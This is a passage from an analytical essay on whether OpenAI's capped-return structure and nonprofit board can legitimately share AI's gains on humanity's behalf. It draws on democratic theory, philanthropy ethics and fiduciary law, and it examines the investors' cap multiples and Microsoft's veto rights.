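Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, apply similar ideas to AI. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they write that because AI affects everyone, its development and use should arguably be under democratic control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they criticize the habit of judging AI governance only by its effects, which they argue risks overlooking the procedures for making decisions.

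Erman and Furendal's commentary *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* has the most direct bearing on OpenAI. It distinguishes a "democratic agent" from an "agent of democracy". A democratic agent decides on behalf of others because they authorized it to, either directly, as when European citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirectly, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. An agent of democracy merely strengthens democratic values such as openness and accountability. Erman and Furendal think technology companies could become agents of democracy but are not democratic agents, since nobody authorized them to act for anyone. Faithfully passing on citizens' concerns would not give a company that authority, which has to come from the citizens, directly or through the governments they elect.

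Erman and Furendal's argument about who makes the rules for AI seems to apply, at least in part, to who divides the profits. A defender of the cap could say that it doesn't, because the two questions are different. But in Erman and Furendal's account, anyone who decides on behalf of others needs authorization, and OpenAI's post about the cap and Altman's testimony to Congress both described dividing wealth on humanity's behalf.

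Erman and Furendal also give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a private body that states gave a mandate, through the Geneva Conventions, to monitor how countries apply humanitarian law. Governments could in principle give a nonprofit a similar mandate to distribute AI profits. Erman and Furendal think such delegation usually goes to organizations with moral authority and rarely to companies, which might make OpenAI's nonprofit a better candidate than its business. However, no treaty or statute gave the nonprofit that role.

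OpenAI has at times promised to share more than money. Seger and colleagues quote Altman's statement that the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance should all be "widely and fairly shared". They treat these as separate goals, though people call all of them "democratizing" AI. Sharing profits gives more people money, while sharing governance gives more people influence over decisions about AI, including who gets the profits. A cap on returns spreads the profits but leaves those decisions to the board.

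Seger and colleagues give governance priority. They argue that wider access to AI or its profits is good only to the extent that it matches the interests and values of the people it affects. They note, for example, that badly managed redistribution can make injustice worse. The public might prefer to receive AI's gains as lower prices, shorter working hours or slower development, and even a nonprofit with a large budget can't learn those preferences by giving money away.

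They also suggest that a company could put a question to a few hundred people, chosen at random to mirror a country's population or the world's, and give them time and access to experts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run a near-global process of this kind. An open online consultation would be cheaper, but they think it has a weaker claim to legitimacy because the participants choose themselves.

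### Whether the excess is a gift or a debt

The democratic argument creates a dilemma for anyone who defends capped returns as a fair way to share AI's gains. If the returns above the cap are a gift, the company was free to choose the amount, but it can't claim to have given the public its due, because the public has no right to a gift. If the public had a right to some of the money, the company was a debtor and had no more standing to set the amount than a borrower has to decide how much of a loan to repay.

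Philosophers of giving have long discussed this dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024), Kant doubted that a rich man's help to the poor counted as beneficence if he was rich because of an unjust government. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that giving what justice demands isn't really charity, and that giving beyond that is more like an optional personal project.

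Cordelli (2016) concludes in *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy* that "Debtors cannot be choosers." When governments secure justice, she argues, people own what they have left after tax and can give it to anything they like. When governments fail to provide what justice requires, the rich often benefit through lower taxes and can buy schools or health care privately, so they owe compensation to those who go without. They should then give as if repaying a debt, rather than choosing the causes they personally favor.

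A defender can respond that the excess partially repays a debt whose size nobody has settled. This is reasonable, since someone who knows he owes a neighbor money, but not how much, should pay something now rather than wait for a court to calculate the total. Cordelli's view is quite close to this. *The Duties of Private Donors*, a chapter of *The Privatized State*, calls the duty to give "transitional" and "provisional" because public institutions should eventually take it over.

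A capped-return structure doesn't look much like the repayment of a debt. A company normally pays its creditors before its shareholders, while under a cap the investors collect first and the public gets what remains. A debtor also can't reduce a debt by agreement with his own business partners, which is roughly what happens when a company and its investors raise a cap. And after a partial payment, the rest is still owed, so a company that claimed to be repaying a debt would have to accept that governments might later demand more. It could hardly lobby against higher taxes by arguing that it had already shared its wealth.

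The size of the debt matters less when the excess is very large, since a defender could plausibly say that the excess covers anything the company might owe. But the public may still not have received it. A borrower who moves the full sum into a fund run by people he selected hasn't yet paid his creditor.

The debt view doesn't automatically support voting on how to spend the money. Cordelli points out in her 2016 essay that creditors don't usually choose the currency of repayment, and she thinks it more important that donors follow principles of justice than that they decide democratically. A board that spent the excess first on urgent needs such as primary education and maternal care might therefore discharge the debt without consulting anyone. In her 2021 essay, however, she argues that donors should share decisions with representatives of the people they hope to help, admit that they lack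 legitimacy, and push for public institutions to replace them. She says that sharing decisions can reduce dependence but can't make philanthropy fully legitimate.

The partial-repayment defense therefore works only for a company willing to treat its cap as temporary and let others correct it. OpenAI called its cap a first step, which is compatible with this, but kept the power to decide the later steps.

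### Charities, bad governments and good outcomes

A critic can attack premise 2 by pointing to ordinary charities. Soup kitchens and private schools serve the public, and hardly anyone thinks they need an election first. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Plutocrats or Pluralists?* goes further and disputes Reich's claim that large donors form a plutocracy.

The usual answer is to narrow premise 1 so that most charities don't count as performing public functions. The political theorist Theodore Lechterman writes in HistPhil (2022) that democracy requires people to decide public matters together and on equal terms, but that philanthropy still has important roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to donors' influence over essential public goods and matters of basic justice. This view would allow a donor to build an opera house but not to decide who can afford to eat.

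This seems right, but it makes premise 1 depend on how much money the company eventually makes. If the hypothetical company pays out $60 billion, the nonprofit's $30 billion is about 7% of what Americans gave to charity in 2017, and treating it as an ordinary foundation would be reasonable, but it would not be if the company pays out $1 trillion. Nobody knows the outcome when investors sign. That uncertainty does little to help OpenAI's case, because it designed the cap for enormous success, where premise 1 is most plausible.

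Another objection to premise 2 is that elected governments also distribute money badly, so their approval may be worth little. Cordelli replies that depending on a government differs from depending on a donor. A government has a duty to support people in need, and citizens can hold officials responsible if they fail to do so, while a philanthropist may lose interest. Citizens also pay into the system they benefit from, whereas people who receive a billionaire's gift can never reciprocate.

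Her reply fits a well-run democracy better than it fits many real ones. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of her book, argues that policymaking by bureaucrats raises problems of legitimacy similar to those she finds in privatization. Governments also have little reason to care about foreigners, who can't vote for them. This is a serious difficulty for a company that promises to benefit the whole world. No global electorate exists, and Erman and Furendal accept that their democratic ideal seems out of reach at the global level. If dividing AI's gains required authorization from such an electorate, nobody could divide them legitimately, not even a national government.

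Cordelli resists the view that a good outcome matters more than its source. Some people hold this view, and a family that escapes poverty with money from OpenAI's nonprofit may not care who approved the payment. Maffettone explains in *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure* that Cordelli criticizes an approach that reserves a few functions for the state and judges the rest only by whether they make people better off than the alternatives would. She thinks this approach reduces government to a supplier of goods and services.

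The outcome-based objection is strong when everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome. Given a choice between $970 billion for a flawed board and the same money for a few hundred investors, most people would choose the board. The objection is weaker when the board has to decide between aims. In Botswana, people who looked at deaths from AIDS saw a success, but deaths in childbirth gave others reason to disagree. Someone had to decide how much each mattered, and measuring the results couldn't show who should make that decision.

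### Legitimacy without full democracy

Because there is no global electorate, some philosophers have looked for a standard between full democracy and no public control. The best-known proposal is by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. Their paper *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) argues that bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which make rules for billions of people who never elected them, can be legitimate without a worldwide vote. That conclusion would loosen premise 2 considerably.

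Buchanan and Keohane judge legitimacy by several criteria, which they don't treat as strict requirements. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, by which they mainly mean violating basic human rights. It should provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive transition costs. Its conduct should broadly match its stated goals and procedures. The more of these criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

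They also argue that the institution must be accountable, which requires standards for its conduct, information that lets people check whether it meets them, and some way to penalize it when it doesn't. They add that accountability to the wrong people doesn't help. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable to its largest donor countries, but this doesn't ensure that it considers the people its policies affect. Outsiders must therefore be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including whose interests count.

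A capped-return company does fairly well on some of this. Paying money to a nonprofit violates nobody's human rights, although a critic could argue that building dangerous AI to earn the money threatens the most basic one. If profits are large enough, the public also gets more than it would from an ordinary company. It is harder to say whether the structure beats feasible alternatives, such as a lower cap or a cap combined with the Windfall Clause. That depends on how low a return investors would have accepted, which only OpenAI and its partners could have known.

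Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it keeps refusing to release the information outsiders need to judge it. OpenAI never published its full payment order, so outsiders couldn't calculate what the nonprofit would receive at a given level of profit. OpenAI fell short by this test, but it could have fixed the problem by publishing the order, without holding an election.

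Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it, and suggest that states might have to reaffirm the founding treaty from time to time. No state gave OpenAI's cap comparable consent. A defender of the cap can fairly reply that this standard is for institutions that make rules and penalize those who break them, while a company that hands out money commands nobody. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, so it isn't limited to treaty organizations. But he was still concerned with governance, and nobody has shown exactly how much of the standard should apply to a company that gives its profits away.

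Even a reduced form of democratic authorization would require accountability to the people meant to benefit. OpenAI's investors had contracts, while the rest of humanity had no agreement, no vote and no way to remove a director.

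## The case that a nonprofit board can act as trustee for humanity

A child who inherits money is in much the same position. She has no contract with the trustee who manages it, she never voted for him, and she can't dismiss him while she is young. Few people think this makes his authority illegitimate, because he has a legal duty to act in her interests and a court will remove him if he steals from her. On the trustee view, a nonprofit board could hold AI's gains for humanity in a similar way, if it too must answer to somebody.

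OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, which a company that existed for its owners could hardly promise. When OpenAI introduced the cap a year later, it added that the new company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims.

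OpenAI could not give eight billion people legal rights by publishing a statement that it owes humanity a fiduciary duty. But "fiduciary duty" has a fairly precise legal meaning, so we can check how much of it still applies when the beneficiary is humanity.

### How trusts and charities work

*The Private Law State* (Davis, 2018) describes fiduciary law as the rules that require people with discretion over someone else's interests to act loyally and carefully. A private trust is the classic case. Suppose a grandmother puts $1 million in trust for her two grandchildren and names a friend as trustee. The friend legally owns the money but may use it only for the grandchildren.

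The grandmother's friend owes the grandchildren loyalty, so he can't use his position to enrich himself. Courts have long been strict about this. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him give it up, even though the child could not have obtained the lease. The friend also owes the grandchildren care, so he shouldn't bet the whole million on one company's stock. Finally, he owes them an account, so he has to keep records and let them see what he has done.

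If the trustee breaks these duties, the grandchildren can sue him, and a court can make him repay their losses and replace him. The grandmother usually can't sue unless she reserved that power when she created the trust, because the right to enforce a private trust belongs mainly to its beneficiaries, regardless of who supplied the money.

A charity has a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. If someone leaves money to relieve poverty in Ohio, no poor person in Ohio owns a share of it, and ordinarily none of them can sue the trustees for spending it badly. The state attorney general enforces the trustees' duties on the public's behalf. Many American charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit, are corporations rather than trusts. Their directors also owe duties of loyalty and care, but courts tend to judge them more leniently than trustees. For example, a director may be able to do business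 with the charity if the terms are fair and directors with no interest in the deal approve it.

According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, OpenAI's founding documents give its charitable purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the private gain of any person". The letter's signatories call the public the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which is true only in a loose sense. Unlike grandchildren who are beneficiaries of a family trust, members of the public would ordinarily have no standing to take the charity's directors to court. The directors' legal duty is to pursue the charity's purpose, and OpenAI's claim to owe a duty to humanity itself is a moral claim that goes beyond that.

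Charity law also changes how we can see the first cap. OpenAI's nonprofit was more than three years old when it created the capped company in 2019. Its directors already controlled charitable property, and they gave investors a claim on future profits in exchange for money to build AGI. On the consent view, the investors made a gift of everything above their caps. On the trustee view, the nonprofit sold them a limited share of something it already held for the public, much as the trustees of an old house might sell part of the grounds to repair the roof. Such a sale can be proper, but the trustees need a fair price, and they can't later give the buyer more land for nothing.

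### What a duty to humanity could require

Beneficiaries' interests conflict even within families. Suppose a man leaves his savings in trust so that his widow receives the income for life and his children divide what is left after her death. The widow would like bonds that pay high interest, while the children would prefer shares that pay little now but may grow. The trustee has to treat both sides fairly, and the trust document at least shows what the man wanted each to have.

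OpenAI's purpose had no such terms. If the hypothetical company's nonprofit received $70 billion and divided it equally among eight billion people, each would get $8.75. Dividing it among the poorest 700 million would give each person $100. The nonprofit could also spend everything on medical research, which might save many lives in 2080 but do almost nothing for people who are poor today. A director could honestly defend any of these choices as benefiting humanity.

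OpenAI has changed the wording of its mission over time. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in its tax filings and found that in 2020 it dropped "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole". The original phrase could refer to a total, so large gains for some people might make up for losses to others. The current wording, "all of humanity", sounds more like a promise that everyone will gain, though OpenAI may not have intended any difference. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years of filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. A charity's legal purpose comes from its founding documents, not its tax forms, so these edits didn't by themselves change the directors' duties. But they make it harder for an outsider to know what to hold the board to.

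The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), a group of advisers appointed by OpenAI, told the company that people had understandable questions about how to carry out its mission in a world where "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

More legal precision probably wouldn't solve the problem. Davis argues that when people apply private fiduciary law to states, the detailed rules often don't fit public problems, while general ideas such as loyalty fit better but no longer determine an answer. The same seems true of OpenAI. One detailed rule lets beneficiaries excuse a trustee's conflict of interest if they all agree, but it is useless when there are eight billion of them. A general instruction to be loyal to humanity applies easily, but it doesn't help a director choose between funding medical research and distributing cash.

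The duty still limits what the board can do. In *The Internal Morality of International Law*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) propose that a public authority's actions must, at a minimum, make sense as something done on behalf of the people subject to it. Torture fails this standard because a government can't torture people on their own behalf, but requiring health warnings on cigarette packages meets it, even though this modestly limits free expression. By the same standard, OpenAI's board couldn't give the excess to its directors' friends or exclude everyone of a certain religion. The OpenAI Foundation's initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and managing the risks and benefits of AI would surely pass, but so would spending the same sum on cash payments, vaccines or schools. The board would still have only its own judgment to guide its choice among a great many acceptable uses.

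### Representatives whom nobody chose

Edmund Burke gave the classic defense of leaving such choices to a representative's judgment. In a 1774 speech to the Bristol voters who had just elected him to the British Parliament, he said that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices that judgment to their opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls this kind of representative a trustee, in contrast to a delegate, who follows the voters' instructions.

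Burke's speech gives OpenAI less support than it might seem to, because he was defending an elected politician's freedom between elections. Bristol's voters could vote him out, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest when he saw he would lose. He later accepted that people could have "virtual" representatives they hadn't chosen, provided they shared the people's interests and feelings, but he doubted that this could last without some actual representation behind it.

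The political theorist Hanna Pitkin explains in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Burke could go this far because he thought of interests as objective and not attached to particular people. If that is right, a wise stranger may understand Bristol's interests as well as its residents do. Some of humanity's interests do seem to be like this. For example, a board can know without a vote that people would rather not die of malaria. But it would need more than wisdom to know whether people would rather have more income or more free time.

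Pitkin also separates three things that elections usually combine: how a representative gets the position (authorization), whether the people represented can punish the representative or get answers (accountability), and whether the representative serves their interests. A politician can win a fair election and then serve only his friends, while an unelected official may work hard for the public. OpenAI's board had no authorization from humanity, so a defender has to rely on accountability and on how well the board serves people's interests.

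According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin thinks a representative must serve people's interests in a way that is responsive to their wishes. The representative need not always do what they ask, but their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". This standard is hard to meet, but a board could try by finding out what people want and explaining its decision when it does something else.

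The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as explaining what one did from accountability as facing punishment for doing wrong. She argues that accountability can rest mostly on explanation, with punishment kept in reserve, if people pick a representative who already wants what they want. An ideal nonprofit director would be such a representative. But Mansbridge's model relies on the people represented to pick carefully, and at OpenAI's nonprofit, as at many others, the sitting directors picked the new ones.

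Many people speak for others without being elected. Laura Montanaro, in *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017), calls them self-appointed representatives. Martin Luther King Jr. was one, and so is the musician Bono, who has lobbied world leaders about debt and AIDS in Africa. Montanaro thinks they can be good for democracy because they reach across borders and speak for people whom elected governments overlook. She also wants the public to treat them as representatives, with duties to the people they claim to speak for. Otherwise, she warns, their obligations might skew toward those who support them through "donations or investment". That risk is a good reason to hold OpenAI to its Charter.

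The comparison fails because Montanaro's representatives mostly try to persuade somebody else to act. Bono could ask the leaders of rich countries to cancel African debt, but they could refuse. OpenAI's board wouldn't have to persuade anyone, because its nonprofit would own the excess. King would also have lost influence if his followers had deserted him, while a nonprofit with $970 billion would keep the money even if the public lost faith in it.

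Governments might still treat OpenAI as a spokesman for humanity, which would give it influence. The philosopher Wendy Salkin has studied how audiences turn people into informal representatives in this way, sometimes without those people's knowledge. She doesn't count such treatment as authorization, which requires a conscious grant of power.

### States as trustees of humanity

Legal scholars have done more work on trustees for humanity than political theorists have, but they usually have states in mind. Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, argues that governments should act as trustees of humanity as well as of their own people. He gives three reasons:

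- People can't run their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that affect them and they have no say.
- Everyone has equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently from citizens.
- Each state has exclusive use of part of the earth, which belongs to everyone, and owes the others an explanation.

The idea has since gained some official support. Benvenisti (2026) points out in *Trustees of Humanity* that the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

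The duties he derives are modest. A government must consider foreigners' interests, give a voice to those its policies affect, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may have to accept some loss. It can have good reasons to put its own citizens first.

A company that builds AGI makes decisions that affect people all over the world, so the first of Benvenisti's reasons could apply to OpenAI. If it does, the board should listen to foreigners, but that doesn't show that the board should be in charge. Benvenisti starts with states that already have public authority and argues for limits on how they use it, describing the duties as "a limiting set of obligations rather than an enabling one". OpenAI's directors had no public authority to limit. If dividing AI's gains is a public function, they would first need to justify having that power.

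Fox-Decent and Criddle's theory is even less helpful to OpenAI. They argue that international law authorizes states to hold public power on condition that they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it. States need this power because private people have no right to dictate terms to one another, even when reasonable and acting in good faith. A private board that decided alone how the world would share AI's gains looks like an example of the problem public authority is meant to solve.

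A defender could repeat that a board doesn't command people by giving them money. That seems right for a modest grant, but less so if the board also controls the company whose products put the recipients out of work.

According to William & Mary Law School, where Criddle teaches, their theory treats international institutions, as well as states, as fiduciaries of humanity. Gowder (2017), in *Institutions and Instrumentalization in International Law*, reads them as saying that each state's duties to humanity are secondary to those it owes its own people, and are shared with other states and international institutions. OpenAI made a bolder claim than this theory makes for any government, since it called its duty to humanity "primary" and didn't share it with anyone.

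Mahatma Gandhi's version of trusteeship does apply to private wealth. He asked the rich to behave like trustees who held their money for the poor (Benvenisti, 2015, *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*). This fits a company's owners well, but it leaves open whether people who already have the money should be the ones to decide how it is spent on others.

Trusteeship also has an ugly history. When European powers met in Berlin in 1885 to settle the division of Africa, they professed concern for the "moral and material well-being of the indigenous populations". Benvenisti keeps the word "trustee" partly because of this history. He thinks it should make people wary, so that a trustee always has to prove that he serves them. OpenAI's Charter uses the word "fiduciary", but Benvenisti considers "fiduciary obligations" a worse term because it lacks this warning.

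### Five conditions for a trustee of humanity

Together, the legal duties and political theories suggest five conditions a board should meet before it claims to act as humanity's trustee.

1. It has a definite purpose. Outsiders must be able to tell when the board has departed from it. "Benefit all of humanity" needs further terms, such as which groups come first or how quickly to spend the money, because almost any decision could otherwise comply.
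2. Its members have no personal stake. They shouldn't gain or lose from the decisions they make for others, whether through shares, a salary from the company or a business that trades with it.
3. It has the information and competence to decide well. Directors need to understand the technology and the finances without relying entirely on the managers they supervise. They also need to know something about the people they serve. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission heard from institutions that represent over 7 million Americans, which is a serious effort but covers less than a thousandth of humanity.
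4. It has a duty to report. The board should regularly publish what it holds, what it decided and why, including decisions that favored investors.
5. Someone outside can enforce its duties or remove its members. This person or body can't depend on the board for money or appointment, and must be willing to act.

Directors who are both independent and well informed are hard to find. Weiss distinguishes a conflict problem, where managers ignore a danger because safety would cost them money, from a competence problem, where they fail to notice it. Outsiders without shares help with the conflict problem but may make the competence problem worse, because founders usually know far more about the product. A board could include both groups and let only the outsiders vote on conflicts of interest, as OpenAI planned to do in 2019, but the outsiders would then depend on the insiders for much of their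 information.

Competent directors may also lack the leverage to act. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the company's nonprofit could override any for-profit interests. Weiss points out that investors, business partners and founders have informal power over a startup because they control the money, computing power or knowledge it needs. Even directors who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

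A board can't make up for failing one condition by doing especially well on another. An enforcer can't do much without a definite purpose to enforce or reports to read. If nobody can enforce the board's duties, people can only trust it to fulfill them, even if its reports are excellent.

### Whether people who can't remove a trustee are wards

Some critics would reject even a board that met all five conditions. If an attorney general can remove a bad director but the beneficiaries can't, the beneficiaries are wards, people the law looks after because they can't look after themselves. Most adults would resent this. Benvenisti quotes C.S. Lewis, who complained that a well-meaning tyranny classes its victims with "infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals". John Locke also described government as a trust, but he thought the people always kept the power to remove a legislature that betrayed it.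 Benvenisti adds that even global taxes that moved money from rich to poor would still treat the poor "as objects rather than as agents". By that reasoning, a board couldn't answer the objection just by being generous.

Supporters of trusteeship can reply that acting on behalf of people who didn't choose you is common and often admirable. Children don't choose their trustees, and a charity hospital's patients don't elect its board. Lawrence and Reder (2025) argue that the International Court of Justice should interpret international law in a way that protects future generations' human rights, and that the court's own legitimacy depends partly on this. Future generations can't appoint the court's judges, and if it were always wrong to act for people who can't remove you, nobody could protect them.

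The reply works best for future people. Nobody can ask them what they want, and elected governments have little incentive to care about them because they don't vote. If AGI's effects last for centuries, most people it affects may not be born yet, so they are a substantial part of the case for a trustee. The comparison with children is weaker. A child's trustee acts for her because she is too young to manage the money, and she normally takes control of it when she grows up. Most living adults can already speak for themselves, and OpenAI never set a date for handing anything over to them.

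The hospital's patients are a better comparison because they are adults. They aren't wards, since the hospital doesn't run their lives and they can usually refuse treatment or go elsewhere. A nonprofit that paid for vaccines would have much the same relationship with the people it helped. But people who relied on it for a basic income would have nowhere else to go. Cordelli objects to this kind of dependence, and the objection gets stronger as the company succeeds.

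A board could weaken the objection by giving people a real voice in its decisions. OpenAI now seems to accept some of this in principle. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, not just AI labs. His statement doesn't repeat the Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity.

Consultation alone wouldn't make the board a trustee. A court or a state official can remove the people in charge on behalf of the child or the hospital's patients, who can't do it themselves. Humanity would need someone with the same power over OpenAI's board who was willing to use it for people who live in other countries and will never know their money is at stake.

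## Who set OpenAI's cap, and whether it was low enough to matter

When OpenAI set its first caps in 2019, it negotiated them privately with each investor. No public body or representative of the intended beneficiaries had a say.

### The multiples and the people who agreed to them

OpenAI's cap varied by funding round. It limited first-round returns to 100x, which it called "commensurate with the risks in front of us", and expected to offer lower multiples as its research progressed.

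The cap seems to have fallen for later investors. Weiss cites a press report of a rumor that Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, announced in July 2019, had a cap of 20x. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investors. By early 2023, Microsoft was aiming for $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

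The nonprofit's board was responsible for the public's side of these bargains. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on conflicts of interest, which was a sensible rule with some gaps. The three directors who were employees needed the investment to keep the company running whether or not they held a stake. Another director, Reid Hoffman, also sits on Microsoft's board, according to GeekWire, and a rule about stakes in the partnership doesn't clearly cover a seat on an investor's board. His charitable foundation had invested too, though its profits would have gone to charity. These ties don't show that the terms were unfair.

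Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that the company had been talking to "everyone involved" for more than a year. He presumably meant staff, donors and investors.

### Microsoft's veto

Court records released in 2026 show how much power OpenAI's largest investor had. They come from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

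According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had supplied a majority of the capital. Microsoft had supplied 85%, so it could block any such decision. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, acknowledged at the trial that its share had at one point reached 98%, GeekWire reported.

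These rights conflicted with one of OpenAI's promises. In March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. A few months later, it needed its largest investor's approval for any merger. OpenAI could have argued that the Charter came first, since all its investors had signed an agreement to that effect, but it would have been arguing with the company that supplied most of its money and computing power.

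Microsoft's veto still gave it less than full control. It had no vote on the nonprofit's board and couldn't raise its own cap unless OpenAI agreed. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That is some evidence of restraint, although people tend not to propose things they expect the other side to refuse.

The 85% figure also allows a rough estimate of when the public would have started to benefit. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the capital, the other investors had put in about $176 million. If they all had caps of 100x and Microsoft's was 20x, as rumored, they could collect up to $17.6 billion and Microsoft up to $20 billion. The nonprofit would then receive no excess until investors had taken about $38 billion. Employees' stakes and later investments would raise that threshold.

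In this estimate, the smaller investors supplied 15% of the money but account for almost half of the threshold. Lowering their multiple from 100x to 50x would have given the nonprofit up to $8.8 billion more.

Altman's emails suggest that OpenAI did not always bargain hard. In February 2021, during talks about another investment, he told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", GeekWire reported. He also wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Neither line mentions the cap, and negotiators often write such things to keep a partner friendly. But if the nonprofit was selling part of something it held for the public, its negotiator should have tried to limit how much the buyer made.

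### What the multiples mean in yearly returns

Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted that the cap mattered much. In an email to chief executive Satya Nadella and other executives on July 14, 2019, she wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but considered it "Sam's call".

Hood was presumably comparing Microsoft's maximum payout, which would be $20 billion at 20x, with the market value of other companies. TechCrunch had similarly criticized the 100x cap in March, suggesting that 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. If the rumor about Microsoft's cap is correct, Hood was unimpressed even by a multiple in that range.

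Multiples are hard to judge without knowing how long an investor has to wait. An investor who receives M times the original sum after T years has earned a yearly return of M^(1/T) − 1. For a single payment at the end, the results are:

| Cap | Paid after 5 years | Paid after 10 years | Paid after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100x | 151% a year | 58% a year | 26% a year |
| 20x | 82% a year | 35% a year | 16% a year |
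| 7x | 48% a year | 21% a year | 10% a year |

Venture capital fund managers often hope to return about three times their investors' money over roughly ten years, or about 12% a year. A return of 25% a year for a decade would be outstanding. Over ten years, OpenAI's first investors could earn more than twice that rate before reaching their cap, and Microsoft, with a 20x cap, could also comfortably exceed 25%. So Hood's description seems fair for anyone who expected success within ten years.

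The table also shows that a fixed multiple becomes stricter over time. An investor who waits 20 years for 100x earns 26% a year, which is excellent, but 7x over the same period is an ordinary return for a very risky investment. Investors therefore have a reason to want a cap that rises every year, and OpenAI reportedly granted one in 2023.

### The argument that the risk justified a high cap

Comparing a cap with a fund's return is somewhat misleading, because the fund's figure is an average that includes failed startups, while the cap is the most that one investment can pay. A venture investor who loses everything on most startups needs a few enormous successes to make up for it.

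Suppose an investor expects to receive either the full cap or nothing, and wants to triple their money on average. The chance of success then has to be at least 3 divided by the cap multiple, which is 3% for a 100x cap, 15% for a 20x cap and 43% for a 7x cap.

A 3% chance doesn't seem absurdly low for OpenAI in March 2019. It had around 100 employees and focused on research rather than commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI, a plan that would alarm most investors.

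Some people at Microsoft had doubts too. According to GeekWire, the company's head of AI research, Harry Shum, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough toward AGI. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella later testified the return could just as easily have been zero. According to Bloomberg, he also testified that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

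But the 3% calculation leaves out moderate success. An investor who sees a 20% chance of a 10x return already expects to double the money on average. Adding just a 1% chance of 100x, or a 5% chance of 20x, raises the expected return to 3x. The case for a very high cap therefore weakens as moderate success seems more likely.

The argument from risk also works better for the first-round investors than for Microsoft. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial license to its technology. Some of its investment would presumably come back as payments for computing, and it could use the technology in its own products. It could therefore have gained from the deal even if its stake in OpenAI had become worthless.

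Even for the first round, the risk explains why investors wanted a high cap, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted a lower one. A 50x return after ten years would still have earned them 48% a year. OpenAI may have tried and failed to raise the money with a 50x cap, in which case it needed the 100x cap to get the investment. Its announcement mentions the risks but doesn't mention any such attempt.

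### Profits that the cap didn't touch

In the same email, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft's revenue from Azure, its cloud computing business, to far exceed any capped return on the investment.

Weiss objects that corporate investors often want early access to technology or new markets, which a cap doesn't limit. This objection applies to much of the industry. Deals that included corporate investors provided 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023, through mid-October. Weiss also cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones like these.

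Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI were largely strategic. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that later became a court exhibit, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, described how the ambition of OpenAI and two Google laboratories was driving the design of data centers and chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that this explained "why I want us to do this". Scott and Amy Hood, the finance chief, then asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire's summary, they argued partly that Microsoft was behind Google and needed a customer that would push Azure to its limits. A cap on returns wouldn't have weakened either motive.

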